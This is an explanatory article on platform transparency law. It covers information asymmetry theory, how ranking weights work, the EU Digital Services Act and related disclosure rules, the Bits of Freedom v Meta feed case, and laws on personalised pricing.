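# Platform transparency law: disclosure duties, researcher access and audits of ranking and pricing algorithms

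## What platforms know and others do not

Platform transparency law requires online platforms to reveal how they rank, price and moderate what people see. Online platforms, such as social networks, app stores, marketplaces and video sites, store material that their users supply and spread it to others. The same laws often cover search engines, which do a similar job for the open web. Nearly all of these services use a recommender system, which is software that chooses and orders the posts, products or results a user sees. Some also use a program to set prices. The company that runs the software can inspect its code, its settings and its records of who saw what, but hardly anyone else can.

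Economists call this information asymmetry, meaning that one side of a transaction knows facts that matter to the other side, which cannot check them. The European Union has the fullest set of legal tools against it in the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 regulation that places its heaviest duties on the largest services.

### Three gaps

A traveller who searches a booking site for a hotel sees a list of hotels and their prices. The site also knows how much commission each hotel pays, whether that commission moved a hotel up the list, and whether another visitor would have seen a different order or price. It can profit from this knowledge without lying, by mixing a few less suitable but more lucrative hotels in among the suitable ones.

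A hotel listed on a booking platform is a business user, a firm that reaches its customers through the platform. It knows its own rooms better than the platform does, but it does not know how the platform ranks hotels. If bookings fall by a third in a week, the owner cannot tell whether a rival cut its prices, guests lost interest or the platform changed its ranking, and so does not know what to fix.

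Platforms hold records of what millions of people saw, and regulators, researchers and the general public do not. Without those records, nobody can tell whether a video site steers teenagers towards extreme diets, or whether a social network gave one party's posts a wider audience before an election, even with a complete record of one user's feed.

### The market for lemons

The classic argument for why such gaps do damage comes from *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970), an article about used cars. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), explaining that year's Nobel prize in economics, called it probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information. A car's owner learns over time whether it is good or a "lemon", but buyers cannot tell, so both kinds sell at the same price. That price reflects the average car and is too low for owners of good cars, who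 keep them. The average quality of the cars for sale then falls, and so does the price.

In a 2004 lecture, *Private Information, Adverse Selection and Market Failure*, the economist David Autor gives an example in which buyers value a good used car at \$2,000 and a lemon at \$1,000, while owners would sell them for \$1,600 and \$800. If 40% of the cars are lemons, the average car is worth \$1,600 to a buyer, which is just enough for owners of good cars to sell. If half are lemons, the average falls to \$1,500 and no owner of a good car will sell. Each unsold good car is a lost gain of \$400, the difference between what it is worth to a buyer and to its owner.

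With many grades of quality, the result can be worse. Akerlof supposes that quality runs evenly from 0 to 2, that owners value a car at its quality, and that buyers value it at one and a half times its quality. At a price *p*, owners offer only cars of quality *p* or less. The average quality of these cars is *p*/2, so buyers will pay at most three quarters of *p*. Because buyers will pay less than the asking price whatever that price is, no cars are sold, even though every owner could find a buyer who valued the car more.

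The car example applies loosely to rankings. A shopping site that orders products by what suits the shopper gives up commission that a less scrupulous rival collects. If shoppers cannot tell the two sites apart, the careful one gains nothing from its restraint and has a reason to abandon it. This missing reward for quality carries over from the car market, but a vanishing market is not the main worry, because many platforms charge their users no money and have kept huge numbers of them. The model also does little to explain the public's information gap, because damage to an election is not a defect in something the user was buying.

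### Why sellers should disclose anyway

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, argued that sellers will reveal their quality without a law requiring it. This looks like the reverse of Akerlof's result from eleven years earlier.

Suppose three equally common types of seller offer goods worth 90, 60 and 30 to a buyer, and each can prove its quality at no cost. If none of them does, the buyer pays the average, 60. A seller with goods worth 90 does better by showing proof and charging 90. The buyer then expects goods without proof to be worth 45, the average of the other two types, so a seller with goods worth 60 shows proof as well. A seller with goods worth 30 gains nothing by showing proof, but the buyer can now infer the quality of its goods from its silence. Grossman's example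 is a sealed box of apples labelled "at least six". A sensible buyer concludes that it holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have put seven on the label.

On this reasoning, a disclosure law adds little to a law against lying, provided the buyer can check the claim. Grossman contrasts the weight of a diamond, which anyone can measure, with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which is too vague to verify. "We show you the most relevant results" is also too vague to verify. All three types of platform can say it, so the buyer cannot tell them apart and again pays 60.

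If sellers have no credible way to disclose quality, the market for the same three types unravels in the other direction. Suppose quality worth 90 costs 70 to supply, quality worth 60 costs 50, and quality worth 30 costs 20. At a price of 60, the average value of the three, the best seller loses money and leaves or cuts its quality. The average of the remaining two is 45, which does not cover the middle seller's cost of 50, so only the worst is left, at a price of 30. Autor describes the two principles as roughly inverse, because good products lower the price of bad ones when sellers can credibly disclose quality, and bad products lower the price of good ones when they cannot. The cost of disclosure also matters. In Autor's example of a market where buyers value paintings 50% more than their owners do, an appraisal fee of \$5,000 means that no owner appraises a painting worth less than \$10,000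 to them.

Two further conditions look doubtful for platforms. First, Milgrom's buyer can tell when the seller is holding something back, in effect by verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know". Milgrom also showed that if the buyer can absorb only a few of the available facts, the seller reports the most favourable ones. A user who reads one paragraph about a system with hundreds of inputs is in that position. Second, the buyer has to know that there is something to ask about. In a model of a single seller, Li, Peitz and Zhao (2014) found in *Information Disclosure and Consumer Awareness* that disclosure becomes less likely as the share of unaware consumers grows.

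Grossman's answer for qualities that nobody can verify directly was a warranty. A buyer cannot judge how well a factory built a car but can see when it breaks down, so the buyer can infer what the seller knows from a promise to pay for breakdowns. Rankings rarely fail in a way that users can see. A traveller who books the second-best hotel never finds out about the best one, so no event would trigger payment under a guarantee.

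### How a ranking works

Why a claim about a ranking is so hard to check becomes clearer from the arithmetic inside one. For each post that it might show, a typical social media system estimates the probability that this user will take each of several actions, such as liking, replying or reposting. It multiplies each probability by a weight that the company has chosen and adds up the results:

$$\text{score} = \sum_k w_k \, p_k$$

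Here $p_k$ is the predicted probability of action $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Posts with higher scores appear higher up. In an example with two posts and two actions, the weight of a like is fixed at 1.

| | Probability of a like | Probability of a reply | Score if a reply weighs 5 | Score if a reply weighs 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| Post B | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.11 |

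Post B, the one more likely to start an argument, ranks above Post A when a reply has a weight of 5 and below it when the weight is 2. The order flips at a weight of 2.5, so changing one number in a settings file can reverse the ranking even though the posts and the user stay the same.

An outsider can see only that A now ranks above B, not why. The same order would result if the reply weight had stayed at 5 and the predicted probability that this user will reply to B had fallen from 0.03 to 0.015, because B's score would then drop to 0.125, below A's 0.15. The outsider therefore cannot tell from the screen whether the company deliberately changed the weight or routinely updated its predictions.

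Twitter, now X, published part of its code in 2023, giving outsiders a rare look at real weights. At first, a like counted for half a retweet and a reply for 27 retweets, according to *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm?* by NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The company then replaced the table, and *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership*, from Landian News, listed the new reply weight as 13.5, half the old one. Posts A and B would have kept the same order, since both weights are far above the tipping point. A platform can therefore halve one of its most important settings without any visible change in the posts an outsider is watching.

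Each weight in such a table multiplies a predicted probability, so a reply weight ten times the like weight does not make one actual reply equal to ten actual likes. People often misread the table as an exchange rate, a mistake that the blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* corrects in its account of X's more recent code.

The 2023 release also omitted or abstracted key parameters, the list of inputs, the trained prediction models and the data, according to the NYU centre. Researchers who want to study the system have to fill these gaps themselves. For *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (2026), a simulation of how posts spread on X, the researchers trained their own prediction model based on the published design. They used the published weights for replies, retweets and likes, and set a weight of 2.0 for quoted posts because Twitter had published none. Platforms also adjust their weights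 frequently, as the Knight First Amendment Institute observed in *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, so a published table of weights is useful only while the company keeps it current.

### Four remedies

Lawmakers have four main tools for these gaps, and the easiest way to keep them apart is to ask who receives what.

| Remedy | Who receives it | What they receive | What they could learn about posts A and B |
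|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Anyone | Published facts, such as an archive of advertisements or a table of weights | The reply weight, if the platform publishes it |
| Explanation | The user or business user concerned | An account in words of how a system works or why it made a decision | That replies count for more than likes |
| Data access | Researchers | Records of posts, audiences and reactions | How many people saw each post before and after the change |
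| Audit | A paid auditor or a regulator | The system itself, with its settings, internal documents and staff | That someone moved the weight from 5 to 2, and perhaps why |

Disclosure and explanation reach the most people, but those people have to take the platform's word, and written accounts of ranking are often too general to test. Data access and audits reach very few people, but they can make a platform's claims easier to verify. In Grossman's terms, they bring those claims closer to a statement of a diamond's weight, which a buyer can check, than to aeclaration that a doctor is the best, which a patient can't easily check. A platform that describes its ranking in public has more reason to be accurate if a researcher or an inspector can contradict it. The tools are therefore complements, and a law with only disclosure and explanation would leave the verification problem Akerlof described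 largely unsolved.

### The Digital Services Act's tiers

The DSA uses all four, though not for every service. The European Commission, in *The Digital Services Act*, describes duties that depend on a service's role, size and impact, with lighter ones for small firms. Some rules apply to every intermediary, including companies that only carry traffic. Hosting services have more duties, and online platforms have more still. Very large services have a further set, which the law firm Allen & Overy counts as the fourth layer in *Layer four very large online platforms*. A service reaches that layer when it has at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population, and the Commission designates it.

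The top layer of duties, which applies only to very large platforms, matters most for transparency. Every platform must tell users why it removed their posts and label its advertisements. *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026) explains that very large platforms must also assess their systemic risks (broad harms such as the spread of illegal content or damage to elections), pay for independent audits, offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, keep a public archive of advertisements, open data to researchers and explain their algorithms to regulators.

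The Commission enforces the Act against very large services, and national authorities enforce it against the rest. Each member state has a Digital Services Coordinator, which also works with the Commission on the very large services based in its territory and decides on applications from researchers who want internal data. Ireland's Coimisiún na Meán was the coordinator for 16 of the 25 designated services on the Commission's July 2026 list.

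Designation is based on size and does not imply wrongdoing, as Rijo (2026) notes in *Explaining VLOP*. It starts from user numbers that the companies publish, so even the first step in closing the information gap depends on the platforms. The counts can depend heavily on method. LinkedIn reports 45.2 million logged-in users and 132.5 million visits from people who have not logged in. The fashion retailer Zalando reports 74.5 million users for its retail business but only 26.8 million for third-party content, and it has contested its designation in court. The Commission need not accept a company's figure, and it made its own determination for Pornhub. Under Article 33, as reproduced in legalblog.ie's *Large Platforms & Engines*, the Commission must also end a designation once a service has spent a full year below the threshold. The adult site Stripchat left the list this way in May 2025.

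The European Commission named the first 17 platforms and two search engines in its April 2023 announcement, *Digital Services Act* (2023). Its latest additions, on 31 August 2026, brought the total to 28, according to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026).

| Kind of service | Designated services |
|---|---|
| Search engines | Google Search, Bing, ChatGPT |
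| Social media, messaging and video | Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, Reddit, Snapchat, TikTok, WhatsApp, X, YouTube |
| Shopping and travel | AliExpress, Amazon Store, Booking.com, Google Shopping, Shein, Temu, Zalando |
| App stores | App Store, Google Play |
| Adult sites | Pornhub, XNXX, XVideos |
| Other | Google Maps, Roblox, Wikipedia |

The group designated in August includes new kinds of service. ChatGPT, with 159.1 million declared monthly users in the EU, is the first AI chatbot on the list. It counts as a search engine because it answers queries partly by searching the web, as Rijo (2026) reports in *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*, so duties that lawmakers wrote for ordered results now apply to a service that composes a reply. Reddit declared 57.2 million users. Roblox, where people build and play one another's games, declared 46.6 million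 and is the first game to qualify, according to Kleffmann (2026) in *European Commission Designates Roblox as Very Large Online Platform (DSA)*. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* gives all three until January 2027 to meet the additional duties. On the day of the announcement, the Commission's press release placed Reddit under Ireland's national coordinator, but its list of supervised services placed it under the Netherlands'.

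## Duties to explain how content and products are ranked

Written explanations are the cheapest transparency tool for platforms to provide. Three EU rules require platforms to explain their rankings in writing, and together they cover far more companies than the 28 very large services. A fourth rule requires the largest services to offer a feed that does not rely on profiling, which means using personal data to predict what someone is like or will do. Lawmakers wrote the rules at different times for different readers, so a booking site may owe one explanation to its hotels, another to its shoppers and a third to everyone who uses it.

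### Four EU rules

The oldest rule is Article 5 of the Platform-to-Business Regulation (2019/1150), which has applied since July 2020 and protects firms that sell through platforms. A marketplace, booking site or app store must state in its terms and conditions the main parameters that determine ranking and why they matter more than others. Search engines usually have no contract with the websites they list, so they must publish a similar description. If a firm can pay to move up, directly or through a higher commission, the platform must describe that option and its effect on ranking.

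Article 5 also requires enough detail for a business to understand whether, how and to what extent the ranking takes account of the features of its goods and their relevance to consumers. Platforms need not disclose the algorithm itself, or details that would help people manipulate results. Under the Commission's non-binding guidelines of December 2020, platforms should explain the ranking factors as well as list them.

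If commission affects the order of results, the booking site must tell all its hotels, but it does not have to tell the owner whose bookings fell by a third why that hotel dropped from fourth place to eleventh on a particular day.

Since May 2022, Article 6a of the Consumer Rights Directive has required online marketplaces to tell consumers, before they buy, the main parameters that determine the ranking of search results and their relative importance. This information must be in a section that consumers can reach directly from the page showing the offers. The same reform banned traders from showing search results without clearly disclosing any payment for a higher position. This disclosure is probably more useful to most shoppers than the explanation of the parameters, because it appears beside the result.

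Article 27 of the DSA extends the duty beyond products to posts and videos, and covers every online platform except those run by small firms. The platform must state in its terms and conditions which criteria most affect what a user sees, why they matter more than others, and how the user can change them. If it offers several ways of ordering items, it must also let users switch between them at any time, from the part of the screen where the items appear.

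That last duty would have little effect on a platform with only one feed, so Article 38 requires very large platforms and search engines to provide at least one option that is not based on profiling for each of their recommender systems. The option need not be chronological. For example, a list of the most popular videos in a country would qualify if everyone there saw the same list.

| Rule | Who must act | Who benefits | What they get |
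|---|---|---|---|
| Platform-to-Business Regulation, Article 5 | Platforms that connect businesses with consumers, and search engines | Sellers and website owners | Main parameters, reasons for their importance, effect of payment |
| Consumer Rights Directive, Article 6a | Online marketplaces | Shoppers | Main parameters and their relative importance |
| DSA, Article 27 | Online platforms, except small firms | All users | Main parameters, reasons for their importance, a control for any choice of feeds |
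| DSA, Article 38 | Very large platforms and search engines | All users | At least one option without profiling |

### The plan to repeal the 2019 regulation

In November 2025 the Commission proposed repealing the 2019 regulation, the oldest of these laws, because later laws partly overlap with it. The repeal is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU technology law. A few articles, including those on suspended accounts, complaints and enforcement, would stay in force until the end of 2032, but Article 5 would not.

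In their *Non-paper on the repeal of the P2B Regulation in the Digital omnibus*, Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands objected to the repeal. They accept that parts of the 2019 regulation duplicate the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, a 2022 competition law for the most powerful platforms. But the 2019 regulation lets a seller turn to an authority in its own country, while the Commission enforces the Digital Markets Act centrally and DSA supervision falls mainly to the country where a platform is based. Göhsl (2026) pointed out in *The EU May Repeal P2B Regulation as Part of Its Digital Omnibus* that repeal would also disturb the Digital Markets Act, which borrows definitions from the 2019 regulation.

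The Council, where the member states' governments negotiate, moved towards the objectors' position. An April working paper, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), proposed to amend the regulation rather than repeal it and to keep Article 5 indefinitely. It would also keep Article 7, which makes platforms disclose any better treatment they give their own products. The June paper, the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), kept this compromise and added a review every three years.

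The Council agreed its negotiating position on the whole package on 21 October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Talks cannot start until the European Parliament has its own position, which Rudl expects in February (*Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). Article 5 therefore remains in force. The April and June drafts make outright repeal look less likely than it did a year ago, but they do not settle what the final law will contain.

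### Japan and China

Japan's 2020 Act on Improving Transparency and Fairness of Digital Platforms resembles the EU's 2019 regulation but applies only to large companies that the economy ministry designates. The first companies designated in 2021 included Amazon Japan, Rakuten, Apple and Google. Designated companies must disclose the main factors behind their search rankings and give business users notice before changing their terms. They must also report to the ministry each year on how they have complied. The ministry collects the views of sellers and others, then publishes its own assessment.

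In Japan, an official closely reads each platform's explanation every year, just after hearing from the sellers. A European platform, by contrast, can post its ranking parameters and hear nothing more unless someone complains.

China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, require providers to tell users the basic principles, purpose and main workings of their algorithms. Providers must also let users switch off recommendations based on personal characteristics or choose a version without them. Services able to shape public opinion or mobilise people must register their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, within ten working days of launch. The filing includes the type of algorithm, a self-assessment and the text the company plans to publish.

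China's regulator released a first list of 30 algorithms in August 2022. In its public entry for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, ByteDance wrote that the system infers users' interests from what they click, comment on, like or dislike, which is about as general as a European disclosure. Companies submit a more detailed self-assessment to the state, so the regulator learns far more from the register than the public does. The same rules order companies to promote "mainstream" values, and part of the register's purpose is to help the government steer what people see.

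### What a reader can predict from TikTok's explanation

TikTok's description of its For You feed, the stream of videos that appears when the app opens, is a fair example of an explanation under Article 27. For years, the company has sorted the inputs into three groups. The first is what the user does, such as liking, sharing, commenting, skipping a video or watching to the end. The second is information about the video, such as its sounds and hashtags, and the third is information about the user, such as language, location and type of device. TikTok says that for most people, what the user does generally carries the most weight.

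A reader can correctly predict from this explanation that someone who watches baking videos to the end will see more of them, and that changing the phone's language will probably have a smaller effect than changing viewing habits. But the reader cannot tell whether a video watched to the end without a like counts for more than one liked and abandoned halfway, because watching to the end and liking are both in the first group. A baker who posts videos also cannot work out why one reached 200 people and the next reached 20,000.

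The description also leaves out how TikTok weights its predictions. The three groups are inputs that TikTok uses to predict what a user will do. TikTok then weights those predictions according to what the company wants, and the description does not give the weights.

A document for TikTok staff, which *The New York Times* obtained in 2021, provided some of the missing information. It gave a simplified score that combined predicted likes, comments, playtime and plays, each with its own value, and described the aim as keeping users coming back and spending time in the app. A parent would learn more from a sentence about that aim than from the list of hashtags and device types.

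The imprecision also matters legally, because no one can check an explanation that is too vague to be wrong. In the earlier example, posts A and B changed places when the weight of a reply fell from 5 to 2. The sentence "replies count for more than likes" is true at both weights, so a platform could publish it before the change and keep it afterwards without saying anything false.

### Publishing the code

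Source code is far more specific. When Twitter published part of its ranking code on 31 March 2023, outsiders could see the main stages of ranking. The system gathered about 1,500 candidate posts for each user, roughly half of them from accounts the user did not follow. It then scored each post and adjusted the order using hand-written rules.

The hand-written rules were the easiest part to read. One multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts, by default fourfold for users who followed them and twofold for other users. People reading the code also found labels that marked whether a post's author was a Democrat, a Republican or Elon Musk, the company's owner. Twitter said it used the labels only to gather statistics, and it quickly deleted them. The code did not reveal whether anyone had acted on those statistics, but a description of the main parameters would not have mentioned the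 labels.

X released the code of a replacement system on 20 January 2026, and Musk promised updates every four weeks. The new system uses a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, to predict from a user's recent actions how they will respond to each candidate post. X wrote that it had removed every input its engineers had designed by hand and most of the hand-written rules. In the published formula, predicted likes, replies and reposts are among the actions that raise a post's score, while predicted blocks, mutes and reports lower it.

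The January release left out the values of the weights, which X withheld for security reasons, as well as the full trained model and its training data. The 2023 release also lacked trained models and data, but the omission matters more now because the 2026 system makes most of its distinctions inside the trained network. In 2023, some of the company's choices were written as rules that a programmer could read. The newer code is shorter and cleaner, but reading all of it reveals less about which posts will rank highest.

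Researchers can still build simulations from such code, as *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* does, but results that rely on a substitute prediction model may not hold for X itself. Publishing code also doesn't prove that the company runs the same version on its servers.

When the Commission fined X €120 million under the DSA, it found that X gives paying subscribers' replies extra visibility, and that the advantage grows with the price of the subscription. The Commission described this as a way to "pay for reach" (Fabbri, 2026, *What the EU’s X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced*). X did disclose what the subscribers' blue checkmark meant, but few users would come across the explanation, because reaching it took three clicks, a pop-up window and a separate help page.

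### Bits of Freedom v Meta

The rules that let users choose a feed have produced a clearer result than those that require platforms to explain how feeds are ranked. In September 2025 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta over Facebook and Instagram. Both apps had a feed without profiling, but users had trouble finding it, and the apps switched back to the profiled feed whenever someone reopened them or moved to another section. The group asked for an urgent ruling because the Netherlands had parliamentary elections on 29 October.

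On 2 October the Amsterdam District Court found that Meta had breached Articles 27(3) and 38. The court reasoned that a user who picks the feed without profiling does so deliberately, and that opening another section of the app is not a decision to reverse that choice. Fabbri (2026) reports in *Ineffective by design* that the judges also considered repeated prompting contrary to Article 25, the DSA's ban on manipulative design, because it wears users down.

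The court gave Meta two weeks to make the choice permanent and easy to access on Facebook's home page, in the short-video section of both apps and on Instagram's Android home page. Each day of delay would cost Meta €100,000, up to a total of €5 million.

Meta replied that any order should lapse after the election and that the changes would take six to twelve months, but they took three. The appeal court suspended enforcement until the end of December, so the new design appeared on 6 January 2026, after the election. About 4% of users had to wait until mid-March while Meta fixed bugs. Most Dutch users can now keep a chronological feed of posts from the accounts they follow, according to Bits of Freedom (2026).

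Shortly before the appeal hearing, Meta withdrew its objections to the finding that it had broken the DSA. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal's judgment of 10 March, *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026), therefore dealt mainly with urgency and penalties. The court doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million, though Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million. Meta would reach the new maximum after 100 days of non-compliance instead of 50.

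Bits of Freedom lost on a smaller point, its argument that the small "v" beside Instagram's "For You" label was too obscure a route to the other feed. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal held that people recognise the symbol as a drop-down menu. On this reading, "directly and easily accessible" does not require a labelled button. The court did not rule on the complaint that the alternative feed lacks useful functions, because Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to it.

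Meta still denies the breach, saying it is "confident in our compliance with the DSA", and plans to contest the matter in full proceedings, PYMNTS reported, citing Reuters. It has also appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which will review only whether the lower courts applied the law correctly. The finding of a breach is therefore provisional. The order covers only users in the Netherlands.

Meta has also objected that these questions belong to the Commission and European regulators, not to courts in single countries. The objection is weak in law because the DSA does not bar private lawsuits, but it has some practical force, since courts in 27 countries could each require a different version of Instagram. The Commission could prevent this by explaining what Article 27(3) requires, but had not done so when Fabbri wrote in July 2026.

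On 17 September 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, adopted guidelines on how the Digital Services Act (DSA) fits with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) t1ell platforms to present feeds with and without profiling equally, to avoid nudging users towards the profiled feed and to honour their choice. While a user has the non-profiled feed switched on, the platform should also stop collecting and processing personal data to profile that user.

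This last point goes beyond the Dutch order. Article 38 concerns the feed the user sees, so a platform could offer a feed without profiling while still building a profile in the background to use if the user switches back. The guidelines treat that as a data protection problem, which data protection regulators can fine separately.

The EDPB's guidelines also leave open the possibility that showing someone particular content could count as an automated "decision" under Article 22 of the GDPR, notably where the consequences are serious. The user could then ask for meaningful information about the logic involved and demand an explanation of their own case, which none of the ranking rules provides. Most feeds would probably fall short of the Article 22 threshold.

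### Whether anyone reads the explanations

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider reject mandated disclosure altogether. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (2011) and a later book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), they argue that it seldom works and that lawmakers like it because it is cheap and hardly anyone opposes it. A disclosure helps only if people notice it, read it, understand it and use it to decide better, and most people never notice it. Simplifying one notice does not solve the problem, because people have to divide their attention among hundreds of them.

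Articles 5 and 27 put the explanation of a ranking in the terms and conditions, which few people appear to read. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in every thousand opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

A common defence of disclosure is that a few careful readers can protect everyone else, because a company that cannot tell them apart from other customers has to offer terms that satisfy them. Bakos and colleagues concluded that the readers they found were too few for this. But it takes fewer readers to expose a false statement. At the rate in their study, one or two in every thousand, 45,000 to 90,000 users of a service with 45 million would open the page explaining its rankings. One of them could report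 a false claim if it were precise enough to test.

Business users have more reason than shoppers to read ranking explanations, because their income depends on the ranking. Even so, a Commission review in 2023 found patchy compliance with the 2019 regulation and low awareness of it among the firms it protects. Awareness may have improved since then. In their paper against repeal, Austria, Belgium, Italy and the Netherlands mention growing numbers of complaints about platforms that break the regulation, and some of these countries had received a "notable number" about ranking. This is modest evidence, because the four countries give no figures and were arguing to keep the law. The complaints do show that sellers take ranking disputes to national authorities, which can then use Article 5 against the platform.

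Ben-Shahar and Schneider criticise laws that expect ordinary people to study information and choose better, so their critique has less force where specialists read the disclosures. Bits of Freedom did not need a large readership to change Facebook and Instagram for users across the Netherlands, and the Japanese ministry does not need one for its annual assessment. But Bits of Freedom won because Article 27(3) requires a control that a judge can look for on a screen. It did not have to prove that Meta's description of its main parameters was inaccurate, which would have been much harder without internal data. Intermediaries and regulators can make a disclosure duty effective even when few users read the disclosures, but they can do little with a disclosure that is too general to be proved wrong.

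People may also leave a control unused. In August 2025 the Commission invited bids for research into how often people change their recommendation settings, including how often they switch to a feed without profiling, so it evidently lacked good figures three years after the DSA became law. Figures from the platforms' older designs would be hard to interpret, because if an app cancels a choice every time someone opens it, low use may reflect the design as much as a lack of interest. The Dutch order makes a better test possible, because Meta's users in the Netherlands can now keep their choice while those in the rest of the EU still have the older design. Comparing the two groups would show how much the interface contributes to any low use.

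## Duties to disclose how prices and pay are set

Platforms can adjust prices as easily as rankings, and shoppers have just as little chance of seeing how. A platform could disclose exactly how much it added to or took off a price, but most laws on consumer prices require only a notice that the price was adjusted. Drivers and couriers are gaining a right to more information, and advertisers on the largest platforms can already demand the actual sums.

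### Two ways to change a price

Personalised pricing means using data about a person to set the price that person is offered. Dynamic pricing means changing a price with demand, supply or time, whoever the buyer is. A booking site can do both at once. Suppose a room costs €100 in the morning, and by evening the site adds 20% for everyone because rooms are running out. It also adds 10% for shopper B because B's past bookings suggest that B rarely compares prices.

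| | Morning | Evening |
|---|---|---|
| Shopper A | €100 | €120 |
| Shopper B | €110 | €132 |

Prices differ along each row because of dynamic pricing and down each column because of personalised pricing. B's evening price of €132 includes €20 extra because of demand and €12 extra because of B's own history, but B's screen shows only the total.

### The EU's notice

Since May 2022, Article 6(1)(ea) of the EU's Consumer Rights Directive has required online traders to tell consumers, before the sale, if they used automated decision-making to personalise the price. Traders do not have to disclose how much the personalisation changed the price. The recitals exclude dynamic pricing that involves no personalisation from this duty. Osborne Clarke's *Digital Fairness Act Unpacked* explains that dynamic pricing is legal in the EU as long as traders state the total price or, if they cannot reasonably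 work it out in advance, how they will calculate it.

The trader need not reveal what data it used, how the calculation works, how much it adjusted the price or even whether it raised or lowered it. If the site's software also assessed A and set the price at €120, A's price is arguably personalised too, and both shoppers get the same notice. The notice does not have to be beside the price. Article 8(2) lists the facts that a trader must show prominently just before the consumer places an order, such as the total price, but personalisation is not on the list. The duty also does not cover passenger transport, such as flights, trains and taxi rides.

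The GDPR's right to an explanation would rarely fill the gap, because a €12 difference on a hotel bill probably falls below its threshold, as do most feeds. EU law also bars companies from using traits such as race or gender in pricing decisions, as the law blog Inside Privacy notes. But a shopper who knows only that a price is personalised cannot tell whether a company broke that rule.

Regulators have still used the notice requirement to change companies' practices. After the Dutch consumer authority objected that the shopping app Wish personalised prices without telling buyers, Wish stopped doing so in 2022. Dutch and Swedish authorities found a similar failure at the dating app Tinder. In March 2024 Tinder promised to tell users when it had personalised a discount. It also promised to give the reason, which Article 6(1)(ea) does not require, for example that the user had shown no interest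 in the standard rate.

### New York's label and other state laws

New York's Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act also requires a notice, but it prescribes the exact words, in capitals: "THIS PRICE WAS SET BY AN ALGORITHM USING YOUR PERSONAL DATA." The notice must appear at or near the price, so New Yorkers are more likely to see it than Europeans are to see theirs. The Act took effect on 10 November 2025, after a federal judge dismissed a free-speech challenge by retailers. The state's attorney general can seek up to \$1,000 for each violation.

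Insurers and many financial firms are exempt, and so are discounts on an existing subscription. A ride-hailing company does not need the label if it uses a passenger's location only to calculate the distance and length of a trip. Uber began showing the label to New Yorkers anyway. It told *The New York Times* that the law was "poorly drafted and ambiguous" and that it based its dynamic prices only on geography and demand. If that is accurate, some passengers are seeing the label on prices that were not personalised. A cautious company has good reason to label every price, since an unnecessary label is less risky for it than a missing one, but customers then can't use the label to tell which prices are personalised.

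Maryland's 2026 law bans large grocery stores and food delivery services from using a shopper's personal data to charge that shopper more, rather than requiring them to disclose the practice. California's bill AB 446 began as a broad ban on using personal data to set prices, but its sponsor had narrowed it to grocery stores by the time it carried over into the 2026 session. AB 325, a California law in force since January 2026, addresses competitors that use a shared algorithm to keep prices high, and does not entitle shoppers to information about their own price.

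### What sellers do

In July 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered eight companies that supply pricing tools or advice, including Mastercard and McKinsey, to hand over documents for a study of personalised pricing. Its staff published initial findings in January 2025. The suppliers they examined had at least 250 clients, from grocers to clothing shops. The data available for setting prices or choosing offers included a shopper's location, browsing history, mouse movements and the items left in an online basket.

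The staff illustrated these methods with hypothetical cases to protect confidential material. In one, a retailer infers that a shopper is a new parent and puts more expensive baby thermometers at the top of the search results. The shopper would pay more, but a pricing label would not apply because each thermometer has the same price for everyone. The findings show what the tools can do, but not how often retailers used them or how much anyone overpaid. Two of the five commissioners opposed publishing the findings so early.

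An earlier European study found little effect on prices. Mystery shoppers visited 160 shopping sites in eight countries for a report that the European Commission published in 2018. Prices for identical products differed in 6% of comparisons, and the median difference was below 1.6%. The sites changed the order of products far more often than the prices. These results are too old to show what retailers do now.

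Consumer Reports, the research group Groundwork Collaborative and the news outlet More Perfect Union found much larger price differences on the grocery app Instacart. In tests published in December 2025, 437 volunteers in four US cities filled online baskets with the same products from the same shop at the same time. The differences therefore could not come from dynamic pricing, which changes prices as demand changes.

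About three quarters of the products had more than one price. The highest price for a product was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. At a Safeway in Washington, D.C., the same dozen eggs cost \$3.99, \$4.28, \$4.59, \$4.69 or \$4.79, depending on the shopper. The differences partly cancelled out across a basket, but totals still varied by about 7%. The groups estimated that this could make a difference of about \$1,200 a year for a family of four. That figure assumes a household consistently gets higher prices, which would be unlikely if prices were assigned at random.

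Instacart replied that it assigned the prices at random, in short tests for retailers, and did not use personal or demographic data. The volunteers' results could not refute this, because they showed that prices differed but not how the software assigned them to shoppers. On 22 December Instacart ended all such price tests.

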